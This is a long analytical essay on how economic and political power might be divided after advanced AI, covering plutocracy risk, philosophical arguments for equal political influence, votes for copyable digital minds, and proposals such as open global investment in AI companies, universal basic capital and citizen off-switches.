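The argument that preserving shares leads to rule by the wealthy depends most on the premise that nothing would replace the leverage people lose as workers. Holdings survive and stay unequal in any share-preserving future, and people would probably lose most of that leverage if AI did nearly all the work. But voters could keep power without their labor being needed if elected governments still controlled the army, the police and the tax office. A majority could then reduce the inequality whenever it wanted to by taxing the largest fortunes.

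This premise is in tension with the best reason for expecting holdings to survive. Alexander thinks property may last because AI systems will obey the law. But the law also requires that election winners take office and that people pay their taxes. An AI system that protects a billionaire's mine because the law requires it should also help collect a tax on that mine. Rulers who can ignore elections can also ignore property rights, so a billionaire they dislike could lose everything.

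Rule by the wealthy therefore requires fairly specific conditions, under which the law protects large fortunes and voters cannot use it to take from them. This could happen if owners protected their property from ordinary majorities, as California's billionaires partly did in 2026, or moved it to countries that would not tax it. Owners might also have enough influence over elected governments to keep them from taxing large fortunes.

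None of this is new, and democracies have survived it so far. But when elections failed people in the past, they could still strike or riot, and the elite had to take that into account. If AI removes these options, a democracy that wealthy people have come to dominate may be much harder to win back.

### Would anyone notice?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, use the term "captured democracy" for a democracy that survives but serves a rich minority. In their model, giving more people formal power makes the elite invest more in informal power, which can partly or fully cancel the change. They find that capture can arise when political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. An elite that cannot abolish elections may still be able to get the economic rules it wants. They illustrate the model with examples from the American South,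 Latin America and Liberia.

People might not notice a slow change of this kind, though they would notice if a government cancelled an election. Carvalho thinks that economic power could become concentrated without attracting much political attention, because each step would be a response to the latest technology. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to hide the change. People could be richer than ever and enjoy lower crime and better public services. They would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice and to draft and carry out laws.

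The usual statistics would not help much in a share-preserving future. Economists who worry about plutocracy often look at whether the rich own a growing share of wealth, and here that share would by definition stay the same. Only the effective value of *a*, which measures how strongly influence depends on wealth, would rise. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.8 in the valley, the ninety small owners' share of influence would fall from 81% to 29%. Each of them would still have one vote and the same share of the wealth. (The author calculated these figures.)

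Wealthy people could buy votes even if each voter had only one. Goldstein and Salib warn that if AIs could vote, anyone might create large numbers of them with preferences like their own, and whoever bought the most computing power would have the most votes, which would be close to a system of one dollar, one vote. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that act for a particular person, or limiting the share of all votes that AIs can have.

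Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much AI contributes to lawmaking, policy and security, and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do. This would be most informative when most voters want something that owners strongly oppose, such as a tax on their assets. If voters sometimes win and the government then collects the tax, they still have real power. If such proposals never reach a vote, the evidence is harder to interpret, since voters may not want them or politicians may have stopped trying.

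It also matters when people discover that their votes no longer count. They can still respond while the economy needs their work and the police might refuse to fire on them, but they may have no way to do so once AI has replaced both the workers and the police.

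## Whether people are owed equal influence

People whose votes no longer had any influence might still be richer and safer than ever. They would have little to complain about if equal votes are valuable only because they lead to good government, but if people are owed an equal say, they would have lost something that money does not replace. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking that people are owed an equal say, and some of these also count against unequal wealth.

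### Being able to see that one is treated as an equal

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) bases his case for equal votes on what he calls public equality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Democracy*, which he co-wrote, gives the argument roughly as follows.

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, so a society should advance them equally.
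2. People often misunderstand other people's interests and their own, and they are biased.
3. People have a fundamental interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals.
4. When people disagree about how to run a society they share, giving each an equal say is the only way to treat them as equals that everyone can see.

The second premise explains why good intentions are not enough. Suppose the valley's large owner decides whether to build the dam and sincerely tries to weigh everyone's interests. The other ninety-nine cannot tell whether he has succeeded, since he may have misjudged their needs in ways that happen to suit him. If everyone voted instead, they could check that each person had one vote.

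Thomas Christiano also thinks that people who disobey a democratic law put their own judgement above their fellow citizens'. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), an extract from *Against Democracy*, quotes his remark that this treats the others "like children". But someone can believe they know more about dams than their neighbours do without believing that their own interests matter more.

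Permanent minorities are a more serious problem for the argument. If sixty barley growers outvote forty wheat growers on every question for decades, the forty have equal votes but may not feel treated as equals in the valley. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), Thomas Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority when it clearly violates public equality, for example by barring one innocent citizen from an election or two. Public equality also guarantees basic liberties and a minimum income. These limits would protect the wheat growers from the worst treatment but would not stop them from losing every ordinary vote.

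He thinks public equality does not require equal wealth, because people disagree too much about economic justice for everyone to recognise any one distribution as fair. A share-preserving future could therefore satisfy public equality if everyone had enough to live on and votes actually decided joint questions.

His argument is also strongest where people have roughly equal stakes. He thinks they do in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests depend on everyone else's. Many modern states are common worlds because their citizens share laws, schools and courts. People who lived in separate star systems and rarely affected one another might not share a common world, and the case for giving them equal votes on each other's affairs would be weaker.

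### Having no superiors

Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, is more concerned with how people stand in relation to one another.

1. People have a claim not to be others' social inferiors, as peasants were to lords.
2. People become superiors by having more power or authority over others, or by having something, such as wealth or noble ancestry, that earns them more consideration.
3. The state enforces political decisions, and those who control the use of force usually determine who has other kinds of power.
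4. A society without superiors must therefore give everyone an equal opportunity to influence political decisions.

Kolodny imagines a society run by ascetic warriors, who give everyone exactly what they are due and gain nothing for themselves. He thinks the warriors would still be a superior class. He makes an exception for people who have greater power but are firmly disposed not to use it, because they recognise that others are entitled to their restraint.

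Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, agrees that people have reason to avoid social hierarchy for its own sake, but denies that unequal political power is itself a form of hierarchy. He thinks unequal power is dangerous because powerful people can use it to create a hierarchy or to get more consideration from everyone else. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* also argues that people can relate as equals when they have different numbers of votes, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just.

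Even if Cox is right, equal votes may be the best available protection against hierarchy. Property-weighted votes would give extra power to people who already receive extra consideration because they are rich. Other citizens would have to hope that the rich never took advantage of that power.

### Votes that are worth the same

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that equal political rights were not enough if some people could make much better use of them.

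1. Justice requires equal basic liberties, including the right to vote and to run for office.
2. Political rights are worth much less to poor citizens if rich ones control parties and campaigns.
3. A society must therefore secure the "fair value" of these rights. Equally able and motivated citizens should have about the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth.
4. Basic liberties take priority over economic gains, so a society should limit inequality if it cannot secure their fair value in any other way.

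Rawls did not require every liberty to be worth the same to everyone. A rich person can travel more than a poor one without stopping the poor one from travelling. But political attention is limited, so people who can buy more of it leave less for everyone else.

Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen write in *The Wealth-Power Nexus* that Rawls thought fair value required either liberal socialism or a "property-owning democracy", which spreads the ownership of capital widely. William Edmundson objects that political equality cannot survive while the means of production are privately owned, so Rawls should have chosen socialism. Alan Thomas defends property-owning democracy. A future that preserved present shares would be neither liberal socialism nor a property-owning democracy.

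Perhaps a society could secure fair value without changing anyone's holdings. In *Wealth, Power, and Equality*, the philosopher Adam Lovett (2025) thinks that banning private donations and restricting lobbying would largely separate wealth from political influence. He notes that money buys much less influence in Sweden than in the United States. But such rules do not stop owners from threatening to move their capital abroad, and full automation could make that threat stronger.

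### Wealth as power over people

Lovett objects to unequal wealth even where it has no effect on politics. He calls his position the Power View.

1. Richer people can pay poorer people to do what they want, and can greatly improve their lives. This gives them power over poorer people.
2. People have a claim against others having more power over them than they have in return.
3. Every inequality of wealth between adults is therefore objectionable, unless those with less have freely accepted the other person's power.
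4. Only complete equality of wealth fully removes the objection.

Lovett uses the case of a doctor to argue that the power to help someone is not always harmless. The doctor discovers a cure for a patient's fatal illness and will supply it only if the patient becomes his servant. The doctor has not made the patient worse off, since the patient would have died anyway, but he clearly has power over him.

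Lovett accepts that people can waive their claim, as patients and students normally do, if they have decent alternatives and can change their minds. But nobody asked the public to consent to Jeff Bezos's fortune. Lovett sees a reason to reduce the largest fortunes even if nobody else gets the money, because that would make everyone else less subordinate.

This argument may apply too broadly. Charm and eloquence also give people power, and Lovett accepts that it would be objectionable if a brilliant speaker could get someone to do whatever the speaker wanted. But he thinks such power is usually small and often mutual. The doctor's case is also unusual because the patient cannot refuse. Someone with a good income can turn down a billionaire's job offer and lose nothing they had before, so it is less clear that the offer subordinates them.

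Economic growth might make offers easier to refuse, depending on how quickly the returns to wealth diminish. Suppose the valley's large owner offers a fortieth of his wealth to a small owner, which would make her seven times as rich. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer, the same fraction of his wealth still makes her seven times as rich. With logarithmic utility, it improves her life by as much as before, so growth that preserves shares does not weaken his power. If returns diminish faster (*η* = 2), the gift does only a thousandth as much good as before. (The author calculated this example.)

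### The case for letting holdings count

The best-known debate about votes and property took place in October 1647 at Putney, near London. Parliament's army had defeated King Charles I, and its officers and soldiers met to discuss a new constitution. Colonel Thomas Rainsborough argued that poor men should have the vote as well as rich ones. He said that "the poorest he that is in England hath a life to live", and that a man was not strictly bound to obey a government he had no voice in choosing.

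Henry Ireton, Oliver Cromwell's son-in-law, wanted to restrict the vote to men with "a permanent fixed interest in this kingdom", mainly landowners and members of trading corporations. He pointed out that a foreigner who lived in England had to obey its laws without helping to make them, and could leave if he disliked them. He also thought Rainsborough's argument would undermine property, because if a man had a natural right to vote simply because he had a life to live, he could claim the same right to any food or clothing he needed.

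Rainsborough replied that God's law against theft already protected property. Another officer, Nathaniel Rich, warned that men without property outnumbered owners by five to one and could legally vote to divide everything equally. Rainsborough answered that if only owners voted, they would make servants of the men without property.

Later history partly supports Rainsborough. Bennett and colleagues note that removing property qualifications in the twentieth century did not lead to widespread expropriation. Ireton's comparison with foreigners would also be much weaker if every habitable place had an owner, because a person without property would have nowhere to go.

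Some who wanted a wider vote at Putney would still have excluded servants and people who lived on alms, because they depended on others and might be afraid to displease them. If AI did all the work and most people lived on payments from owners, this rule could exclude nearly everyone. But equal votes would still carry the danger the rule was meant to prevent, because people who depend on somebody's generosity may vote as that person wishes.

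Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gave a different defence of property.

1. People may acquire things that nobody owns, provided this does not leave others worse off.
2. They may then sell these things or give them away, and the new owners are entitled to them.
3. Whether a distribution is just therefore depends on how it came about, however unequal it is.
4. A majority that takes justly acquired property wrongs its owner, even if everyone had a vote.

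This argument would protect holdings from voters, but it would not give owners extra votes on war or criminal law. It also depends on how people got their property. Nozick accepted that past injustices call for correction, and a future that simply preserved present shares would preserve the proceeds of theft and conquest.

Nozick also questioned whether majority rule makes people free. He imagined a slave whose cruel master gradually becomes kinder and lets him work where he likes. The master then hands control to all of his 10,000 slaves except this one, and they decide together what he must do. Eventually they let him vote too, but his vote matters only if theirs are tied. Nozick asked when the man stopped being a slave.

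Voters exercise power over one another. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues that power over others is justified only if it protects the rights or interests of those subject to it, so nobody is entitled to an equal share of power regardless of the results. In *Between Abundance and Scarcity* (2020), Matt Prewitt compares an election to two generals who count each other's troops and agree that the smaller army will surrender. He supports democracy but thinks people should recognise that it rests on force.

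These points are a reason to limit what majorities may decide, but they do not show that owners should have more votes. If it is objectionable for 51 of the valley's owners to rule the other 49, it is hardly better for four to rule 96. Peter Singer argues that people who insist on getting their own way on shared matters are in effect claiming to be dictators, and that an equal say is a fair compromise between such claims. Nozick's slave would have a stronger complaint if the others decided matters that concerned only him.

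### Equal votes beside unequal wealth

Most democracies combine equal votes with unequal property. Bennett and colleagues call this arrangement fairly modern. Most people in earlier societies expected wealth and political power to go together, and some city republics redistributed land to keep power from becoming concentrated. Modern liberals tried to separate wealth from political power. They thought people should be free to pursue their own interests in the market, but should have an equal say in the state because nobody can escape its laws.

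According to Prewitt, this compromise assumes that control over the state is fixed, so one person can have more only if another has less, while wealth can grow, so one person can become richer without making anyone else poorer. Democracies therefore keep votes equal but let people's fortunes diverge.

Prewitt rejects both. Even a dictator with complete formal authority relies on poor information and on subordinates he cannot watch, so much of what his government does is outside anyone's control. If citizens were better informed, they could all gain more control over their government at once.

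Prewitt objects to the assumption about wealth, arguing that property rights are partly rights against other people. Someone who buys a field can now call the police to remove anyone else, though their physical relationship to the soil hasn't changed. The philosopher John Locke thought people could claim unowned things if they worked on them and left "enough and as good" for others. Prewitt thinks much modern wealth fails this test, including land in Manhattan and the data that technology companies collect from their users.

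Wages and useful inventions can make one person richer without harming anyone, but people's *shares* of wealth must still add up to 100%. Suppose, in the author's example, that the valley's resources double from 100 units to 200 and the large owner gets the whole increase. Nobody else has become poorer, but his share has risen from 40% to 70%. He can now win any vote counted by holdings and outbid everyone else combined for anything scarce. The compromise therefore works only if a society prevents larger shares from bringing more control over joint decisions.

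In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argued that societies should distribute different goods for different reasons, such as medical care according to need and public honours according to merit. He thought money could buy yachts and paintings but should not buy votes, court verdicts or public offices. He accepted considerable inequality within each sphere, as long as success in one did not bring success in all the others.

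Unequal wealth matters less the more spheres of life a society closes to money. But somebody has to enforce the boundaries between spheres, and Walzer recognised that people with political power can easily use it to dominate other spheres. Lovett would add that the market is also a sphere where some people have power over others. It is hard to decide when ownership amounts to that kind of power.

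### An empty galaxy and an air supply

Suppose one woman owns an empty galaxy, while everyone else lives comfortably elsewhere and has plenty of unclaimed galaxies to choose from. She has enormous power over things, since she can rearrange billions of stars, but nobody has to obey her or needs anything she has.

Now suppose a man owns the only air plant in a settlement of a thousand people on Mars. His plant may be worth a tiny fraction of her galaxy, but everyone will die if he turns it off. The residents have equal votes, but he can threaten to stop the air if they propose a tax he dislikes.

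Bennett and colleagues distinguish three views of what power in an economy is. The author has applied them to the two cases.

| What counts as power in the economy | The empty galaxy | The air supply |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian view: force or fraud | None, if she acquired it honestly | None, if residents freely agreed to his terms |
| Economic view: the ability to influence prices | Little, because there are many other galaxies | Very great, because he has no competitors |
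| Radical view: property itself | Great, because she owns so much more than others | Great, because he owns what everyone needs |

The libertarian view doesn't account for what most people would find alarming about the air supply. On the radical view, both cases are wrong, although the woman's neighbours have far less to fear than the residents on Mars. Lovett could reply that the woman might offer people stars in return for their services. But they could easily refuse, and even the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so nothing useful she sent from it would reach them for millions of years.

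Nozick objected to some monopolies, and wrote that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. But he held that a medical researcher who invents a drug may set his own terms, since people without it are no worse off than if he had never invented it. The owner could make the same argument about his plant, because there would be no settlement without it.

Lovett's doctor is in almost the same position as Nozick's researcher, but the two philosophers reach opposite conclusions. Nozick compares people's situation with what it would have been without the invention, whereas Lovett asks how far the inventor can now control them. Lovett's question seems more relevant to residents who were born on Mars or have built their lives there, because they cannot go back to never having needed the air.

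Walzer discussed the town that the railway-car manufacturer George Pullman built for his workers in Illinois in the 1880s. Pullman owned its houses, shops and public buildings. Walzer argued that owning the property did not entitle Pullman to govern the people who lived there. In 1898, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered his company to sell the property it did not need for manufacturing.

Pullman's workers could at least move to another town. Prewitt thinks a small private zone might be acceptable if people could easily avoid it, but that a world made up of such zones would not be. Poor people would have to keep moving from one exploitative owner to another, and the owners could agree not to compete for them. The settlers would be safer with a second air plant, a regulated price or a guaranteed way home, even if the first plant stayed privately owned.

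The galaxy might also give its owner power over people. She could fill it with inhabitants who depended on her for energy, which would put them in the same position as the settlers, or she could use it to build an army. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that a society with access to resources in space could outgrow the others until those others were powerless in a conflict. They conclude that existing property arrangements do not provide a stable framework for space.

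### Voters who can be copied

All the arguments for equal influence assume it is clear who counts as one person. Future computers might run digital minds, which could include uploaded human minds and AI systems with their own experiences and interests. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, asks what would happen to "one person, one vote" if such minds could be copied repeatedly.

One answer is to give digital minds no vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) explains what might be wrong with this by describing Emma, an AI whose mind resembles that of an ordinary adult. She has to follow laws and social rules but cannot vote, own property or form her own political views. If she has the same interests as a human citizen, Rainsborough's argument for the poor applies to her too.

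If every copy gets a vote, however, anyone who can afford enough copies can win an election. The valley's large owner would need only 99 copies of himself to outvote the other 99 people. Copying would not increase his influence if votes were weighted by holdings, because he and his copies would still have 40 units between them.

The formula for voting weights shows what happens between these extremes. If a person with wealth *w* divides it equally among *n* copies, including the original, their total voting weight is

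*n* × (*w*/*n*)ᵃ = *n*^(1−*a*) × *wᵃ*.

Copying therefore multiplies the person's weight by *n*^(1−*a*). With a hundred copies, the weight rises a hundredfold if votes are equal (*a* = 0) and tenfold if *a* is 0.5, but stays the same if votes are proportional to property (*a* = 1). (The derivation is the author's.) This gives property-weighted votes a practical advantage, whether or not owners deserve more say. Blockchain organisations count tokens for a similar reason.

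In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could become a huge majority even without cheating. Democratic principles would then entitle them to control the government, including its payments to humans and its rules about property. Societies could avoid this by favouring humans, but Shulman and Bostrom compare that option to past doctrines of racial supremacy and urge caution. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and experiences should have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on and however they came into existence.

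They think this principle still allows special rules about copying. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, people who made copies might have to share their own vote with the copies. A society that would accept this rule for humans could fairly apply it to digital minds.

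If the valley's large owner made 99 copies of himself under this rule, he and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote, so he would gain nothing. This seems fair on the day he makes them. But suppose the copies then live separate lives for fifty years, and some come to hate the dam that others love. They are now a hundred people with different interests, yet they still share one vote. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that it may be unclear whether even an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

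In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify equal voting or regulate the creation of such minds. It might also limit the political power of illegal copies, to discourage people from making them. They accept that this could treat minds with the same moral status differently, but think there may be overriding practical reasons for it.

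Goldstein and Salib explain why copying AIs threatens elections more than markets. Equal votes work among humans partly because raising children is expensive and parents cannot reliably choose their children's political opinions. Markets already work when one person directs a great deal of activity, such as a trader whose software makes millions of transactions a day. AIs with their own goals would need legal rights and duties, but they could take part in markets without breaking the way markets basically work.

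Besides excluding AIs that act for a particular person or capping the share of votes that AIs can have, Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting how many AIs people can create. They also suggest requiring random variation in the political views of new AIs. This would help stop a developer from training a million new minds that all agree with him, a problem that vote-sharing does not solve if the minds are not copies of anyone. A law could also require developers to give new AIs basic liberal values, though then the government would be shaping its own future voters.

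Goldstein and Salib do not choose between these options, partly because the right one depends on whether AIs have well-being that matters morally and how it compares with human well-being. They think many of the rules would have to be in a constitution, because otherwise a majority of AI voters could repeal them. But such a constitution might permanently limit the votes of minds that did not exist when people adopted it. Those minds could object, as Rainsborough did, that they had no voice in choosing the government they had to obey.

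## Proposals for dividing control after advanced AI

Some decisions about advanced AI are divisible, such as what each person uses an AI system for. Others are joint, such as which goals a company trains a system to pursue, because those goals affect everyone who lives alongside it. A plan for sharing control of AI therefore has to settle who makes each kind of decision. A plan that spreads money widely may still leave the joint decisions to a few people.

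### Shares that anyone can buy

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests leaving AGI to companies and letting people worldwide buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He thinks this is roughly how things already work, so he is partly arguing against nationalising AI development.

In his main example, a single American company called AGI Corp leads the field. Individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He hopes that charities with a mission to benefit everyone will own a significant part of it. All shares earn profits, but some carry more votes than others.

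| Class of share | Votes per share | Who might own it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | Founders and other key parties |

Bostrom chose these numbers only as an illustration, and would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread. But they show how far votes can depart from ownership. If the founders own all the class C shares and everyone else owns class A, the founders need only about 0.1% of the shares for a majority of the votes. With ten votes per share, they would need about 9%. (The author calculated these figures.)

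The American government would keep the power to ban products, vet AGI Corp's staff and halt development until the company met safety standards. It would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. AGI Corp could make these promises harder to break by putting data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort.

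Shareholders would decide what AGI Corp builds and sells, within limits set by the host government. Americans could influence the company as investors and the government as voters. People in a poor country would mostly have to rely on their own government, which could regulate AI products inside its borders. Bostrom also expects that if AI advances very quickly, nobody will be able to write regulations fast enough, and much will depend on the judgement of whoever holds the key positions at the time.

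He gives three main reasons for the model. Property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company, and rivals who could buy a stake might be less inclined to race. Companies could adopt the model immediately, whereas a United Nations project might take many years to set up and would need the support of governments that have little reason to give it.

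Bostrom argues that the model would also be fairer than an American national project. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. Even if they all had equal control of a national project, the Gini coefficient for control would be about 0.96, because everyone else would have none. He estimates a lower coefficient, 0.90 to 0.92, for worldwide share ownership.

Bostrom's model does better on the Gini coefficient, but the national project would need more people to agree on joint decisions. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. If people owned AGI Corp in proportion to their wealth and each share had one vote, little more than 1% of the world's people could outvote the rest. Winning a vote in the national project would take half of all Americans, or about 2.1% of the world's people. (This calculation is the author's.)

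That assumes Americans would control the project. Bostrom doubts this and points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Franklin Roosevelt died.

Bostrom accepts that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who cannot afford them, and let those people decide democratically how to vote. This would help them act together, but their combined vote would still depend on how many shares others could afford to buy for them.

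Another objection is that the model rewards early investors. Anyone may buy shares, but only at the current price. Suppose the valley's large owner pays 5 units for half of an outside company that is worth 10 units. By the time his neighbours can invest, it is worth 1,000. If the small owners spend all 15 of their units, they get 1.5% of the company, although at the first price they could have bought the whole of it. (The example is the author's.)

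Early investors can argue that they should have more say because they risked losing their money. That risk is a reason to let them keep their profits, but a weaker reason to give them more say over how AI affects everybody, because people who never invested have just as much at stake in whether the AI is safe. Bostrom suggests spreading ownership widely when AGI Corp first sells shares to the public, though this cannot spread the shares that earlier investors keep.

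Early investors' fortunes might not make much difference to other people's comfort. Bostrom notes that if someone ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every person alive could have ten solar systems. He adds that many people also want to have more than others, and no amount of growth can give everyone that. But owning ten solar systems would not give a person a say in what AGI Corp trains its AI to do.

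Bostrom intends his model for the period before AI far surpasses people. He expects that governance may need fundamental changes after that, but he also thinks the model would shape the starting conditions for any later system. In a future that preserves resource shares, an early advantage in owning AI companies could last indefinitely.

### Voting rights at Anthropic

Anthropic, a leading AI company, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public. The filing shows investors how the company plans to divide its votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors more freedom to put a public purpose ahead of profit.

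Anthropic's IPO filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

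If the founders vote together, they decide any general matter that needs a simple majority. The other shareholders have nearly half of the votes but cannot change the result, like the valley's other ninety-nine people when the large owner holds 51 units.

The trust is a check on the founders, but perhaps a limited one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, because together with the employees they can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for ensuring good corporate governance in general, not AI safety in particular.

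This arrangement does not give shareholders influence in proportion to what they own. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, but somebody who bought a tenth of the company still could not defeat the founders on a general matter. Popular AI notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but that it concentrates authority in a small group. The public does not get the say that Bostrom hoped wide ownership would bring. People who buy the shares on offer can spend their profits as they like, but the founders and the trust will make most of the joint decisions.

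### Giving citizens income or capital

Many people cannot afford to invest in AI companies, so governments might give them money or capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Philip Trammell and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI rank the main plans for doing this by how much control over capital each would give citizens. They leave aside how a government would raise the money and how much.

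| Plan | Divisible decisions | Joint decisions about the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Citizens spend cash as they like | Owners decide, within laws made by elected politicians |
| Public wealth fund | Citizens spend the dividends, if the fund pays them out | The state votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Citizens spend the dividends and may be free to sell the assets | Citizens can vote as shareholders |
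| Capital with off-switches | Citizens can also direct or stop particular machines | Citizens can vote, and can withhold their machines if they lose |

Philanthropy would give citizens even less control than a basic income. Owners might all keep giving because each expects the others to refuse to cooperate with anyone who stops giving. Trammell and Ho point out that a shock, or a new agreement among the owners, could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

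Shares also weaken the threat to move capital abroad, compared with a basic income. A public fund or a citizen who owns part of a company can still receive dividends after the company leaves, though the new host country could tax the company or restrict foreign shareholders.

#### Spreading half of the capital

Suppose the valley introduces universal basic capital by collecting half of what everyone owns and dividing it equally. Each person gives up half of their holding and gets half a unit back. (The author calculated the figures for this example and its variations.)

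| | Holding before | Holding after | Group's total before | Group's total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large owner | 40 | 20.5 | 40 | 20.5 |
| Each of the nine middle owners | 5 | 3 | 45 | 27 |
| Each of the ninety small owners | 0.17 | 0.58 | 15 | 52.5 |

The small owners now direct 52.5% of the valley's resources in divisible decisions, up from 15%. The large owner is now 35 times as rich as each of them, down from 240 times.

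Even a very large redistribution of property is a poor substitute for equal votes when votes in joint decisions are weighted by property. After the redistribution, the small owners can outvote everyone else by 52.5 to 47.5, but only if nearly all of them vote the same way. Fifteen of the hundred people can outvote the rest, whereas four could before. If everyone voted by coin toss, the large owner would still decide the result about 95% of the time, compared with 99.6% before.

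Trammell and Ho suggest that a democratic fund that uses its votes aggressively might give citizens more control over companies than scattered individual shares would. In the valley, if a fund held the 50 units that the government collected and citizens decided by equal vote how to use them, any 51 people who agreed would control those 50 units as well as their own. Together these are always a majority, so counting votes by holdings would give the same result as giving each person one vote.

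This depends on citizens really controlling the fund. An official who could use its votes as he liked would be more powerful than the large owner was. Individual shares avoid this danger because citizens cast the votes themselves.

#### Why not just give people cash?

People who want capital could buy it with a basic income. Trammell and Ho see this freedom to choose as an advantage of cash, but give three reasons why a government might provide capital directly. People may save too little because they are used to supporting themselves by working. Large investors may have access to better investments, so a public fund could manage money more efficiently than millions of small savers. Concentrated ownership can also harm people who took no part in the sales that led to it.

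The valley illustrates this last reason. Suppose that after the redistribution, sixty of the small owners each sell their half unit to the large owner, who pays out of his income. He then has 50.5 units and can decide every vote counted by holdings. Each seller may have got a good price, and no single sale made much difference, but together the sales give him control over everyone, including those who refused to sell. A government could prevent this by restricting sales, as some plans for universal basic capital do, but citizens would then have less control over their own property.

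The main argument for giving people more than cash is that once they lose their leverage as workers, they may not be able to make the government keep paying. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Every rich country supports large groups whose work the market does not value highly, such as retired and disabled people, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent this support from continuing indefinitely. Taxpayers fund a legal system that makes other taxpayers pay, and this arrangement can last as long as enough of them expect it to.

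Those examples are encouraging, but they come from countries that still need workers. Most workers expect to retire, and many have parents who depend on a pension, so a government that cut pensions would face opposition from workers as well as retirees. The examples show that people can receive support without working, but not that the support would continue if hardly anyone worked.

#### Machines that people can switch off

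Off-switches are meant to replace the power to strike. Each citizen would own some machines or buildings and have a device to direct, shut down or even destroy them. Trammell and Ho accept that this may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed system would be extremely dangerous. They include it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

In the valley after redistribution, the small owners could together shut down 52.5% of the capital, close to the share of output that American workers could withhold in a general strike. One small owner could shut down only about 0.5%, so this power would grow with the number of people who used it, unlike the power of a weapon that can destroy everything.

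But machines differ in importance. Somebody whose half unit included the dam's controls could threaten the whole valley, just as the owner of the air plant on Mars could threaten its residents. The large owner would also have switches for his 20.5 units. The switches would work only if nobody could bypass them, so citizens would have to trust whoever built and maintained the system.

### An equal say over what AI pursues

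All these plans divide income or capital. A more direct approach would give every person an equal say over the AI's goals. Commenters discussed this in 2025 under *Moral Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong that proposed aligning AI with the good of all sentient beings, not only humans.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Julian Bradshaw objected that only humans would be a source of values, so animals would count only as far as humans cared about them. He thought this was not quite just.

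Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that this confused morality with game theory. In his view, every person would ideally like the AI to follow only their own values, but people include one another because they need to cooperate to avoid fighting over it. Nobody has to negotiate with animals, and people who care about animals can use their own share of influence to protect them.

Habryka's preferred rule was "each alive human one vote". His argument went roughly as follows.

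1. A race to control powerful AI could destroy most of what everyone values, so nearly any reasonable division of influence is much better than a race.
2. Rivals still have to agree on a particular division. The more complicated the proposal, the more there is to dispute.
3. An equal division stands out. It is a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which means an option that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it.
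4. People would also want to check the instructions that developers give the AI, and simple instructions are easier to check.

He thought the rule was a fairly small extension of what democracies already do. Because it would count only people alive at the time of the agreement, it would also prevent anyone from gaining votes by copying themselves later, but it would give no vote to people born afterward.

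Another commenter thought the rule too implausible to be worth much discussion as a practical solution. This commenter expected a few powerful people, some of them representing countries, to negotiate an improvised deal that gave far too much weight to heads of state and employees of AI companies. The commenter knew of no bargain that had weighted everyone in the world equally, and added that most democracies do not weight even their own citizens equally. Habryka replied that an unequal deal would alarm the people it left out, who would start racing, and the deal would collapse.

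Someone else pointed out that countries do not hold referendums on whether to use nuclear weapons. Habryka answered that a nuclear attack leaves no time for one, while people could take longer to decide on an AI's values. But as someone replied, countries do not hold referendums on their nuclear strategies either, even though those are not urgent. Existing democracies mostly let citizens choose leaders, who then make the most important decisions.

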